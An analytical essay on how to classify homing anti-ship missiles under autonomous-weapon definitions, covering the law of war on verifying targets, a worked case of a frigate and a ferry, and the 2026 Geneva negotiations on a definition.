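Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of war, reached a similar conclusion by asking who selects the target. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, she divides a weapon's work into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some fire-and-forget weapons can perform all four to some extent. They still count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target at some point, even if that target was only "a hostile radar emitter" or the infrared image of a tank. That person might be the commander who gives the order, the airman who pushes the button or even the programmer who assembled the training data. If choosing the target can mean any of these people's roles, armed forces can call almost anything semi-autonomous, and the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous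 weapons is "one without difference".

One of her examples is Harpy, which she lists among the weapons considered semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz, writing a month later, treat it as a clear case of a weapon that selects its own targets. The line between the two categories was not clear in 2015, since specialists could put the same munition on opposite sides of it.

The directive's glossary addresses part of her complaint. As Sari points out, the 2023 version defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which seems to exclude the programmer.

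In the later *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, Roff (2016) argues that when a weapon scans an area for a radar signature or a face, it is searching for a target that a person has already selected by setting the parameters or marking the area. She calls such weapons automatic and would regulate them. She would ban truly autonomous weapons, which learn and change their intermediate goals while deployed. By this definition, the old torpedoes are automatic, and so is a drone sent into a city to find anyone whose face matches a stored image. Roff thinks it unlikely that armed forces would use automatic weapons against people, but her definition does not rule it out.

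In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) argues that autonomous weapons are already in service. She calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets independently, using conclusions drawn from the information it gathers and limits set in advance. She includes the requirement about conclusions to exclude simple landmines, which only react to a trigger. She admits that this boundary may look arbitrary, since a mine that weighs whatever steps on it is not very different from a simple one.

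She finds lock-on-after-launch munitions harder to classify than those that lock on before launch. As she reads the directive, a seeker's search does not count as target selection because people have set limits on what the munition may attack. But she points out that every autonomous weapon will have such limits, since no one will just order one to "eliminate the enemy".

Crootof uses the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to explain what selection means. In one mode, which resembles a semi-autonomous weapon, the owner picks a dirty patch and the robot cleans it. In another, which resembles an autonomous weapon, the robot works out the size of the room and cleans all of it. Crootof classifies a machine by what it is capable of, so she counts a Roomba with both modes as autonomous even if its owner only ever uses the first.

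Crootof's chart of weapons places munitions that attack "specific, pre-selected targets" among the semi-autonomous ones. For homing missiles, that category is hard to combine with her test of capability. Whether the target is specific or general usually depends on how the crew use the missile, and most homing missiles are physically able to hit a ship that nobody chose. Her test would therefore move most lock-on-after-launch missiles out of the semi-autonomous group.

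Denying the difference also doesn't settle what to do about these weapons, since the same premise can support banning more weapons or accepting more. Crootof concludes that existing autonomous weapons make a complete ban less likely to succeed, while Gubrud asks whether their existence shouldn't spur efforts to stop them. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory" and argues from this that there is no moral difference between them.

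### Three shots at a frigate

Suppose a navy has a missile that has no data link, can recognise one class of enemy frigate, and does not learn in flight. A crew could fire it in three situations.

In the first, a patrol aircraft has reported the position of one frigate and found no other ship within 20 kilometres of it. The report will be ten minutes old when the seeker switches on. At 30 knots, the frigate could by then be anywhere within about nine kilometres of the reported position. No other ship could have entered that area at the same speed, so if the aircraft missed nothing, the frigate is the only ship the missile can hit.

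In the second, the same frigate is in a busy strait, and the report is again ten minutes old. With one other vessel per 50 square kilometres, the circle holds about five others on average. Under the formula Jacques uses for munitions searching among false targets, a seeker that accepts every vessel has about a 20 per cent chance of reaching the frigate first and about an 80 per cent chance of hitting something else. If it rejects nine out of ten other vessels, those chances become 78 and 22 per cent.

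In the third case, the crew send the missile to attack any frigate of that class within 100 kilometres, and nobody has picked out a particular one. The area is about 31,400 square kilometres, so even at the lower density of one vessel per 500 square kilometres, it would hold about 63 other vessels.

| View | One frigate, alone | Same frigate, busy strait | Any frigate of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
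| Scharre and Horowitz | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Gubrud | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, and banned |
| Roff, in 2016 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Crootof | Autonomous, because the missile is capable of the third shot | Autonomous, for the same reason | Autonomous |

None of these views distinguishes the first shot from the second, although the chance of hitting a bystander rises from almost nothing to between 22 and 80 per cent. Scharre and Horowitz come closest. They describe lock-on-after-launch weapons as constrained in time and space to ensure that they attack only the chosen target, which a crew firing into the strait cannot ensure. But their definition depends on what people intend, and the crew intend to hit the same frigate both times.

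Only Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the first shot from the third in their definitions. Gubrud does so only through his list of exemptions, which apply to weapons rather than to individual shots. He would ban LRASM even for use against a frigate alone at sea. If his treaty exempted an older missile with a cruder seeker, a navy could still fire it into the strait, where it would be more likely than LRASM to hit a ferry. He could answer that he aims to prevent an arms race, and that the safety of a single shot is the wrong measure for that.

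### Intention, probability or search area

The second and third shots really do differ in what the crew intends. In the second, if the crew learned after firing into the strait that their frigate had left, they would want to stop the missile. In the third, they wouldn't mind, as long as another frigate of the class was there. But a crew can intend to hit a particular ship while knowing little about where it is. The submarine captain in The Submarine Review's example intended to hit one particular cruiser, and fired along a line that might have been 180 miles long.

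A test based on probability accounts for the strait case, while one based on intention does not, but probability is not sufficient either. In the third case, a seeker could be so good that 99 of every 100 ships it hit were enemy frigates of the right class, and still no person would have chosen any of those ships. A probability test would also need a threshold, and whether a missile met it could depend on whether a fishing fleet had left port.

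Search area is the easiest of the three to measure, and engineers can limit it through the missile's fuel supply and settings. The third shot covers more than 120 times the area of the first. To search that area, a radar sweeping a strip 20 kilometres wide would have to travel nearly 1,600 kilometres, over three times LRASM's published range, which supports Scharre and Horowitz's point about fuel. But only one of the first two shots endangers a ferry, even though both cover the same area, about 254 square kilometres.

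A more useful test is how far the crew's choice determines which ship the missile hits. Suppose a second enemy warship is five kilometres from the frigate in the strait, and the crew choose that one instead. The two search circles would overlap by about two-thirds, so a seeker that accepts any vessel would often hit the same ship whichever warship the crew chose. If the frigate is alone, the crew's choice determines which ship is hit. By this test, the difference between choosing a target and finding it is real, but it is a matter of degree. A crew with an old report and a crude seeker can have little control over which ship the missile hits, even when they sincerely mean to hit a particular one.

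### The cost of a wide definition

Gubrud's definition covers many weapons that few people want to ban, including the Javelin. Crootof objects that it lumps together weapons with very different levels of human involvement. Scharre and Horowitz make a similar complaint about minimum standards for human control proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group to which Gubrud belonged. They write that those standards, if applied strictly, would forbid kinds of weapons that date back to the catapult.

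They add that guided weapons have reduced civilian casualties, so a rule that covered them could do harm. This argument is strong for guided weapons in general but weaker for the ones in dispute here. They give the example of hitting a particular building, or one floor of it, but bombs guided by satellite or laser can do that without searching for anything. Anti-ship missiles that lock on after launch did not replace the bombing of cities, and their benefit to civilians is harder to show.

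Gubrud replies to the charge that his definition is too broad by saying that it bans nothing by itself, since the list of exemptions decides what is banned. States would then argue over the list, because each will want its own missiles included. Gubrud accepts this and expects "old-fashioned horse trading". His approach does change who has to make the case. Under the directive, officials can exempt a new missile from review by classifying it as semi-autonomous, whereas his treaty would cover the missile until other states agreed to exempt it. This is a considerable advantage for anyone worried about the next generation of seekers, but it is also the main objection for a navy that wants one.

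### What an outsider can check

A foreign inspector examining the missile from the three frigate shots could tell roughly how far it can search from its fuel tank and engine, and whether it can receive orders from its antennas. But the inspector could not tell from the hardware whether its crews will fire it at one ship or at a class of ships. An American official can read the manuals and the written classification, while a foreign government has to trust the Pentagon. Just Security observes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

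Battlefield evidence may not settle the matter either. A 2021 UN report discussed the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. The drones reportedly needed no data connection to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. A wrecked drone would not show whether someone had marked its target before the link was lost.

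The rival definitions would be only somewhat easier to police. An inspector applying Crootof's test wouldn't need to consult the manuals, because a weapon's capability is enough to meet it, but a software update can quickly add or remove a capability. Gubrud's test depends on whether a person intervened, and he concedes that a weapon that waits only for a human "Go" could easily be modified to operate without it. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz's view that arms control in this field would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques".

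As a partial remedy, Gubrud proposes keeping an encrypted record of each human decision to attack and the data behind it, so that investigators could verify that a person was in control. This would work for a drone whose operator approves the target on a screen. It would work less well for a missile without a data link, because the seeker locks on to an object after contact with the operator has ended, and the impact destroys the evidence.

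A record made at launch could still preserve the age of the crew's position report, the traffic they had detected, and the limits they set on the search. An investigator could use it to judge whether the crew had followed their tactics, techniques and procedures, which can't be determined from the missile or its wreckage. But it would also reveal how a navy finds enemy ships and how often it loses track of them, and navies are very reluctant to disclose either.

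## When must a target be verified under the law of war?

The law of war applies to a homing missile whether or not anyone classes it as autonomous. The main rule on verifying targets is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, anyone who plans an attack or decides to carry one out must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, notes that the duty is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

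When a missile locks on after launch, the crew can verify a frigate as the target before they fire, but they cannot yet confirm that the missile will home in on that frigate.

### What attackers have to do

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. States drafting the protocol rejected a stricter text under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military. The British delegation considered that text unrealistic. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still hits the wrong target has therefore not broken this rule. Under New Zealand's military manual, commanders are to weigh the reconnaissance available, the quality of the information they hold, and the risk to their own forces of gathering more. On that basis, a crew with a patrol aircraft near the target has to check more than a crew without one.

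States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. These standards concern doubt about what a target is and do not directly cover doubt about which object a missile will home in on.

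Several related rules also apply:

- An attack is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if nobody directs it at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.
- An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.
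- Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- If they learn that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, they must do what they feasibly can to call off or pause the attack.

The last rule offers little protection once a missile without a data link is in the air, because no one can then cancel the attack.

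### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, classifies the object under the law, and confirms that this object is the one the weapon will strike. He calls the last task individuation and argues that the duty to verify is incomplete without it, because the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or things. For example, an attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

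*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, 2026), which gives a shorter version of the argument, concludes that an operator who has chosen a particular target can complete all four tasks before launch. If the weapon has to find members of a class, the operator can complete only the legal classification before launch, and only for the class as a whole.

| Task | One selected frigate | Any frigate of a class |
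|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Crew, before launch | Crew before launch, then the seeker in flight |
| Judge its reliability | Crew, before launch | Seeker in flight, to a standard that people set beforehand |
| Classify the object in law | Crew, before launch | People classify the class before launch |
| Fix which object it is | Crew, before launch | Seeker, in flight |

The middle column fits a fixed target, such as a bridge, better than a moving one, such as a frigate. Sari describes this case as an attack on a preselected target "at a known location", but the crew know a moving ship's location only as of the last report. They can identify the frigate before launch, but they can only predict that the missile will find it. A 2025 US government paper that he quotes implies the same, perhaps unintentionally, when it describes an operator who "anticipates" that the weapon will lock on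 to the intended target.

That prediction is weak when the report is old and the sea is busy. Sari's fourth task is then incomplete at launch, even though a person has selected a particular frigate.

### Widening the search

Sari comes close to this point in a footnote about release parameters, the conditions and settings under which a crew launch a weapon. He writes that if the crew widen these parameters so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the weapon "shades into" the kind that selects its own target. A Harpoon crew do something like this when they fire along a bearing with the radar on from the start.

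Sari doesn't say how wide is too wide, but the word "shades" implies a scale, which the US directive lacks. The directive treats a shot along a bearing like one at a frigate alone on the ocean, but on Sari's analysis the bearing shot leaves more of the verification to the seeker. An old position report can unintentionally have the same effect, because it forces the crew to search a larger area.

If the seeker chooses the object, verification remains unfinished until it does. Sari argues that nobody can properly judge proportionality before then either, because both the harm and the military advantage depend on what the weapon strikes and what is around it. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or break off the attack when a problem arises that it cannot handle.

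A missile without a data link cannot return the decision to a human operator, and he accepts that judging proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Breaking off the attack is more realistic. Engineers could make an anti-ship missile destroy itself if its seeker detected two acceptable ships instead of one. This would save some bystanders, but an enemy could defeat the missile with a single decoy. The safeguard would also fail if the frigate had left and a ferry had taken its place, because the seeker would then detect only one ship.

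### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks people must complete the legal assessment before an autonomous weapon starts to operate. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, allows machines to perform technical tasks but reserves decisions about lawfulness for people. The paper treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

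This is possible only under tight limits. The ICRC would confine such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks, in places without civilians, and would limit how long and how widely they operate. One of its examples is a weapon sent to attack a certain type of troop carrier. The attack would be indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger the weapon, or did not know whether other objects could trigger it.

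Sari has three objections. First, the line between technical and legal tasks is unclear, since a seeker that compares a signal with a profile is gathering and evaluating the information that the law requires. Second, nobody can verify a specific object before the weapon has found one. Third, the ICRC itself says that attackers must keep their information up to date and continue checking during the attack where feasible, and only the machine can do this when the weapon selects its own targets. He argues that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if people had to complete every legal determination before activation, and the ICRC does not go that far.

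The second objection is strong as a reading of Article 57, but the ICRC has a practical answer. If every object in the area that could trigger the weapon is an enemy warship, the user knows the target will be a military objective without knowing which ship the weapon will hit. Judging proportionality in advance is harder, but it is manageable if no civilians are nearby. Sari's approach could permit an attack in a more crowded area if the machine were reliable enough. Judging that reliability would depend heavily on tests of how often a seeker accepts the wrong object, and developers have published very few of them.

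The ICRC's strict test applies only to weapons it defines as autonomous, and its paper does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a "pre-defined" target. The test therefore covers a missile sent to find any frigate of a class, but apparently not the same missile fired at one chosen frigate in a crowded strait, even though it may be more likely to hit a ferry there.

The ordinary rules still apply to that shot. According to the paper, anyone using precision-guided munitions must understand how the guidance works to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy uses countermeasures. By the same reasoning, a crew firing into the strait would have to know which objects the seeker cannot distinguish and how it behaves after flying through a cloud of chaff.

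### Naval rules on torpedoes and missiles

Additional Protocol I applies the detailed duties in Article 57(2) to naval attacks that may affect civilians on land, but those duties do not directly govern an attack by one ship on another. For operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the separate law of naval warfare. Kraska (2025) writes in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* that the law of naval warfare is looser than the law on land, and that significant parts of it will look unfamiliar to lawyers whose experience comes from Iraq and Afghanistan.

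One of the oldest weapons rules in the law of war is in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which was mainly about naval mines. It forbade torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. Torpedoes of that period ran on a set course, and one that missed could float like a mine until a passing ship struck it.

Part IV of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), a restatement of the law by a group of experts, updated the rule. It prohibits torpedoes that do not sink or otherwise become harmless "when they have completed their run". The change of wording matters for homing torpedoes because one that passes its target and turns back for a second attack has arguably missed its mark but has not completed its run. Under either wording, the rule protects ships from a spent torpedo, but not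 from one that homes on them by mistake while still running.

The San Remo experts also considered missiles fired over the horizon, but decided only that crews must follow the general rules on telling targets apart when using them. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's commentary describes a "severe controversy" over whether to go further. The group discussed requiring self-destruct devices and technical systems for acquiring targets, but adopted neither requirement. It also did not prohibit fire-and-forget weapons. The participants left out the self-destruct requirement and the prohibition on the grounds that these weapons travel too fast for a commander to reconsider after launch.

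This reasoning was not very convincing even then. A Harpoon fired at a ship 100 kilometres away flies for about seven minutes, which is long enough for a commander to change the attack if someone sends a warning and the missile can receive orders. A self-destruct device doesn't need anyone to reconsider, since the missile can trigger it automatically after passing the target's expected position. Early Harpoons already destroyed themselves when they found no target.

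The general rules cover part of the problem. Paragraph 46 of the manual requires attackers to take all feasible measures to find out whether anything that is not a military objective is in the area of attack. This duty applies more directly to the problem of the acquisition area than the duty to verify the target does, because it requires the crew to look for other ships as well.

The most recent restatement is *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, first published in 2023, which sets out existing law without proposing new rules. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) reports no major changes in the second edition. Sari cites the Newport Manual among the manuals that tie verification to the specific object under attack. Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, lists the targeting of passenger ships among the subjects on which the manual departs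 from the San Remo text. That disagreement matters less when a missile homes in on a passenger ship by accident than when a navy wants to attack one. Neither manual is a treaty, though navies and courts may use them as evidence of the law.

### A ferry enters the area

Suppose a patrol aircraft identifies an enemy frigate and reports its position to a destroyer 100 kilometres away. The aircraft also reports a ferry 12 kilometres from the frigate, heading towards it at 20 knots. The destroyer's crew confirm the identification and fire three minutes after the report. The missile's seeker switches on seven minutes after launch, when the report is ten minutes old. To allow for the frigate's movement, the crew have set the missile to search everything within nine kilometres of the reported position.

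When they fire, the ferry is about ten kilometres from that position, just outside the search area. It crosses the boundary almost two minutes later and is about three kilometres inside when the seeker switches on. The missile locks on to the ferry and hits it.

The crew verified the frigate by gathering information they had good reason to trust and correctly classifying the ship as a military objective. If the duty to verify covers only what the crew meant to attack, they probably met it. Their mistake concerned the rest of the area, and the rules on precautions are a better basis for judging it. The San Remo Manual's presumption in favour of protected vessels does not help much either, because it applies when an attacker doubts how a vessel is being used, and nobody on the destroyer had any doubt about the ferry.

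The danger was foreseeable because the crew knew the ferry's position, course and speed, and a simple multiplication would have shown that it would be in the search area when the seeker came on. The crew checked that the area was clear at launch, but they should have checked whether it would be clear when the seeker came on. The US directive's clause on homing munitions correctly refers to this later time, "when the seeker activates".

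If the aircraft had not detected the ferry, the answer would depend on what the crew should have known. Judges assess attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Ferries follow regular routes and usually keep to timetables, so a crew could often expect one even if no sensor had picked it up. A fishing boat that had switched off its transmitter would be much harder to foresee.

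Whether the crew could feasibly have avoided the accident depends on the state of the fighting. They could have searched a smaller area, at the risk of missing the frigate, or waited for the ferry to pass. At 20 knots, the ferry would have needed about 34 minutes after the report to reach the far side of the search area, if the frigate stayed roughly where it was. A captain whose ship is about to come under fire from the frigate cannot reasonably wait that long. If the frigate is sailing home, waiting is probably feasible, as long as the aircraft can keep tracking it.

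A data link would also change the case. The ferry was inside the search area for about five minutes before the seeker switched on. If the aircraft was still watching and the missile could receive an abort command, the duty to cancel the attack would apply, and failing to send the command could itself be a violation. If the missile had no link, the question would be why the crew chose it. The ICRC argues, about autonomous weapons, that the rules on precautions may require using a weapon that allows human intervention if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The same reasoning would count against a crew who fired an old Harpoon when they also had a new one with a data link.

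Proportionality is harder to apply. The San Remo commentary accepts that merchant ships may suffer collateral damage from attacks on military objectives, but that describes a ferry damaged by an explosion on the frigate better than a ferry hit instead of the frigate. In the second case, the attack harms civilians and brings no military advantage. The rule also refers to harm that "may be expected". If the crew had thought there was a one-in-five chance of hitting a ferry with 300 people on board, it is unclear from that wording whether this would count as 60 expected deaths or as an outcome the crew did not expect.

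The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces. Individuals can be responsible too. Under the British manual, the duty to take precautions applies to anyone, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, who has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. That certainly includes the captain, and probably the officer who set the search area. A war crimes conviction would be much harder to obtain, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. An officer who honestly failed to work out where the ferry would be is more likely to face military discipline. If everyone took all feasible precautions, the ferry's passengers may have been killed without anyone breaking the law.

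Responsibility is also hard to assign when several people share the work. The aircraft's crew reported the ferry correctly, the targeting officer entered the right position for the frigate, and the captain saw a clear search area on the display. Each did their job, but nobody worked out where the ferry would be seven minutes after launch. If the navy's procedures did not assign that task to anyone, much of the fault lies with the people who wrote and approved them.

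## Would new international rules cover these munitions?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons its 128 member states consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held three expert meetings before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group's latest task was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which does not commit members to a treaty. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others want.

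Whether new rules would cover homing munitions depends on how the group defines a lethal autonomous weapon. If the definition covers a Harpoon, future rules could limit how far and how long the missile may search; otherwise, only the existing law of war applies. In September 2026 the group adopted a text that probably leaves out a missile fired at one particular ship, but covers the same missile when a crew send it to find any ship of a class.

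### How the definition changed

In November 2024 the draft covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. That would almost certainly have included missiles that lock on after launch, because a weapon only had to identify and engage a target to be covered. Even if the crew have selected a frigate, the seeker still has to identify an echo as a target.

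The drafters then dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December, as Sari recounts. Under the December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon had to identify, select and engage a target by itself. A government could argue that a Harpoon was outside this definition because its crew select the target. But the draft also provided that a weapon still counts if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", and a crew arguably do this when they enter a ship's expected position and a switch-on distance.

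In March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested an exception. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Pakistan's delegate later recalled that it excluded a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack choose "the specific target or targets". By June the exception applied when they determine "the specific target or group of targets", and in August the chair proposed adding a second "specific" before "group".

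Brazil's delegate said the exception was meant to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, which have existed for a long time. Its wording does not depend on whether the weapon locks on before or after launch, so it excludes both a Javelin whose gunner has checked the lock and a Harpoon, which has no lock for its crew to check before launch.

### The American argument for an exception

In a working paper submitted in September 2025, the United States argued that the definition should exclude lock-on-after-launch weapons because the operator has an intended target and "anticipates" (a word Sari quotes from the paper) that the weapon will lock on to it. On this view, a person has already chosen the target, and the seeker only carries out that choice. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category is based on the same reasoning.

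The American argument is convincing when the crew's expectation is well founded, as it is for the frigate alone at sea in the earlier example. In the busy strait, though, a missile that accepts every vessel had only about a one-in-five chance of reaching the frigate first. So the argument supports an exception only for shots where the crew have good grounds for their expectation, not for every shot at a chosen ship.

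China's delegate raised a broader objection, telling the group that emerging technologies should not include weapons that have existed for a long time and warning that the definition might cover missiles. Ukraine's delegate said an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it. The group needs consensus, and many armed forces rely on missiles that find their targets in flight and would resist new rules for all of them.

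Sari defends the exception on legal grounds. The duty to verify a target concerns the specific object under attack, so he thinks the definition should depend on who determines that object. He would also drop "identify" again, because he thinks that if people make every selection decision, a weapon that identifies and attacks is just attacking a preselected target. But when the target is a moving ship, the crew's decision does not determine which echo the missile will follow, and "identify" describes that step.

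### The case for a broad definition

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". This description could cover many homing missiles, but it doesn't settle the question, because the crew's input determines where the missile looks and sensor processing determines which object it follows. The three groups do not mention homing missiles. They warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, and want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

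Norway gave the fullest argument for a broad definition at the group's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026. Its delegate said that a definition creates no obligations, so including a weapon does not ban it. The delegate argued that states can exempt weapons later, once they know the rules, but that widening a narrow definition is much harder. Norway thought a weapon deserves attention if it runs for a long time or searches a wide area, even if its operator has determined the target. Other delegations had already called for a broad definition in September 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation.

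A state with many such missiles has no guarantee that other states will agree to exempt them later. Norway tried to reassure these states by saying that certain fire-and-forget munitions raise no particular concerns about human control. Brazil was similarly relaxed about existing ones, because they operate for a relatively short time and their operators know more about the circumstances of the attack. Both were too generous, because a missile can hit the wrong ship even on a short flight. The Harpoon that killed a sailor on the *Jagvivek* flew for less than six minutes.

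Brazil was more worried about a weapon that is aimed at a specific target but can search for it for hours or days. It proposed that the exception apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". In a United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon session, Ireland's delegate called the existing exception a loophole, because an operator's assessment of the target gets less reliable the longer and farther the weapon operates.

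The worked example supports them. The area where the ship might be was about 254 square kilometres after ten minutes, but after six hours it would be about 330,000, enough to hold some 660 other vessels at the same density. A crew who send a munition to search for six hours may have chosen one ship carefully, but for most of that time their choice gives the munition little guidance about where to find that ship.

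Switzerland, Panama, Nigeria and Ireland supported Brazil's wording, and New Zealand and Norway thought it might help. Germany was interested but said it might need small changes. One problem is that nobody who fires a Harpoon determines all the circumstances of the engagement. The crew know roughly when the missile will arrive, but a ferry may enter the search area before then. A strict reading would therefore bring most lock-on-after-launch missiles back into the definition, while a loose one might leave out a munition that searches for six hours. A time limit, or a limit on the age of the target information, would have been clearer, but states would have struggled to agree on a number with only days left.

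### Weapons that attack objects

Some governments proposed other changes to the definition that could have excluded anti-ship and anti-radar missiles. Russia wanted it to require "causing death to a person", arguing that it would otherwise also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. China wanted it to cover weapons designed to kill people. A HARM is designed to destroy a radar and a Harpoon to disable a ship, so their makers could have argued that neither was a lethal autonomous weapon, however it found its target.

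Norway objected that a definition based on deaths would leave a weapon's status unknown until someone fired it. It also pointed out that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which may kill people or destroy things, so design intent is very hard to prove. The December draft already covered weapons used against objects. On the last evening, the chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose.

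### What states adopted in September 2026

The longest argument about the exception was over the phrase "specific group of targets". The Red Cross feared that people could read it as a category, such as tanks in general, and proposed "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh favoured this wording because it makes clear that a person has determined each target within the group. Switzerland also supported it, giving the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Russia rejected the Red Cross wording, and Spain would accept the extra "specific" only where the chair had put it.

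Pakistan's delegate said the phrase mattered because armed forces in practice define groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exception would be so broad that it defeated the definition, and a munition sent to attack any object of a certain kind over a wide area would not be covered. Pakistan would have preferred to remove groups altogether. Failing that, it asked the chair to record that a group defined only by its characteristics is not specific.

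He did much of this on 4 September, a few hours before the text was adopted without a vote. In a formal statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, he explained that a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon a category or class and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack.

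The adopted text almost certainly keeps the exception, including the words "specific group of targets". The chair explained that phrase as part of the paragraph he meant to adopt the same evening, and Türkiye, which had insisted on keeping the exception in full, said at the same meeting that it was ready to join the consensus. The text probably leaves out Brazil's addition, since the chair's explanation does not mention time or circumstances.

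He then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, so the group's official adoption date is Friday 4 September although Reuters reported the agreement on Saturday. In the Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

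InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, quotes the agreed description as covering one or more weapons that can together identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. Without the exception, that description could include many homing missiles, and a reader could easily conclude that they are all covered.

### Comparing the Geneva exception with US policy

As the chair explained it, "specific group of targets" is about as narrow as the US term "specific target group", whose definition also allows a particular formation and rules out a general class. The main difference is that the Pentagon's definition is in the directive's glossary, while the chair in Geneva gave his explanation orally. A state could later argue that it agreed to the text but not to everything he said about it.

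The two sets of rules differ more in what else they require.

| Use of the missile | US directive | Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|
| At one frigate, with procedures for keeping the area clear | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| At one frigate, with no such procedures | Does not clearly qualify as semi-autonomous | Outside |
| At any ship in a particular flotilla, with the same procedures | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
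| At tanks from a formation that has since scattered | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| At any tank in a town over several hours | Autonomous | Inside, on the chair's explanation |
| At any frigate of a class | Autonomous | Inside |

The US clause on homing munitions makes their classification depend on procedures for keeping other ships out of the acquisition area. The wording debated in Geneva requires only that someone has determined the target, so its exception also covers munitions fired without such procedures. A state could therefore fire a missile at a chosen frigate without checking for ferries, and the missile would still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The attack might break the law of war, but new rules written only for autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

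The Pentagon and Geneva tests also apply at different times. The Pentagon classifies a missile by all its intended uses, so one that the Navy plans to use both ways needs senior review. The Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do, as the chair stressed, but its exception depends on what people have determined for a particular attack. The same missile could therefore fall outside the definition when a crew fires it at one particular frigate, and inside it when they send it to find any frigate of that class.

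This could work for rules on how crews use a weapon, but it works badly for rules on design, testing and legal review, because engineers and lawyers finish most of that work before anyone has a target. The simplest solution would be to apply the design, testing and review rules to every missile that can search for a class of target, and to use the exception only for rules about individual attacks.

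The tank formation that scatters before the drones reach it remains a problem under both systems. The chair's explanation covers how people determine a group, but not how long the group counts as specific after its members disperse.

### What coverage would mean for a homing missile

Governments that want these munitions left out of the rules may be overestimating how much they would have to give up. The December 2025 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires, but it did not propose to ban autonomous weapons as a whole. It also recommended limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.

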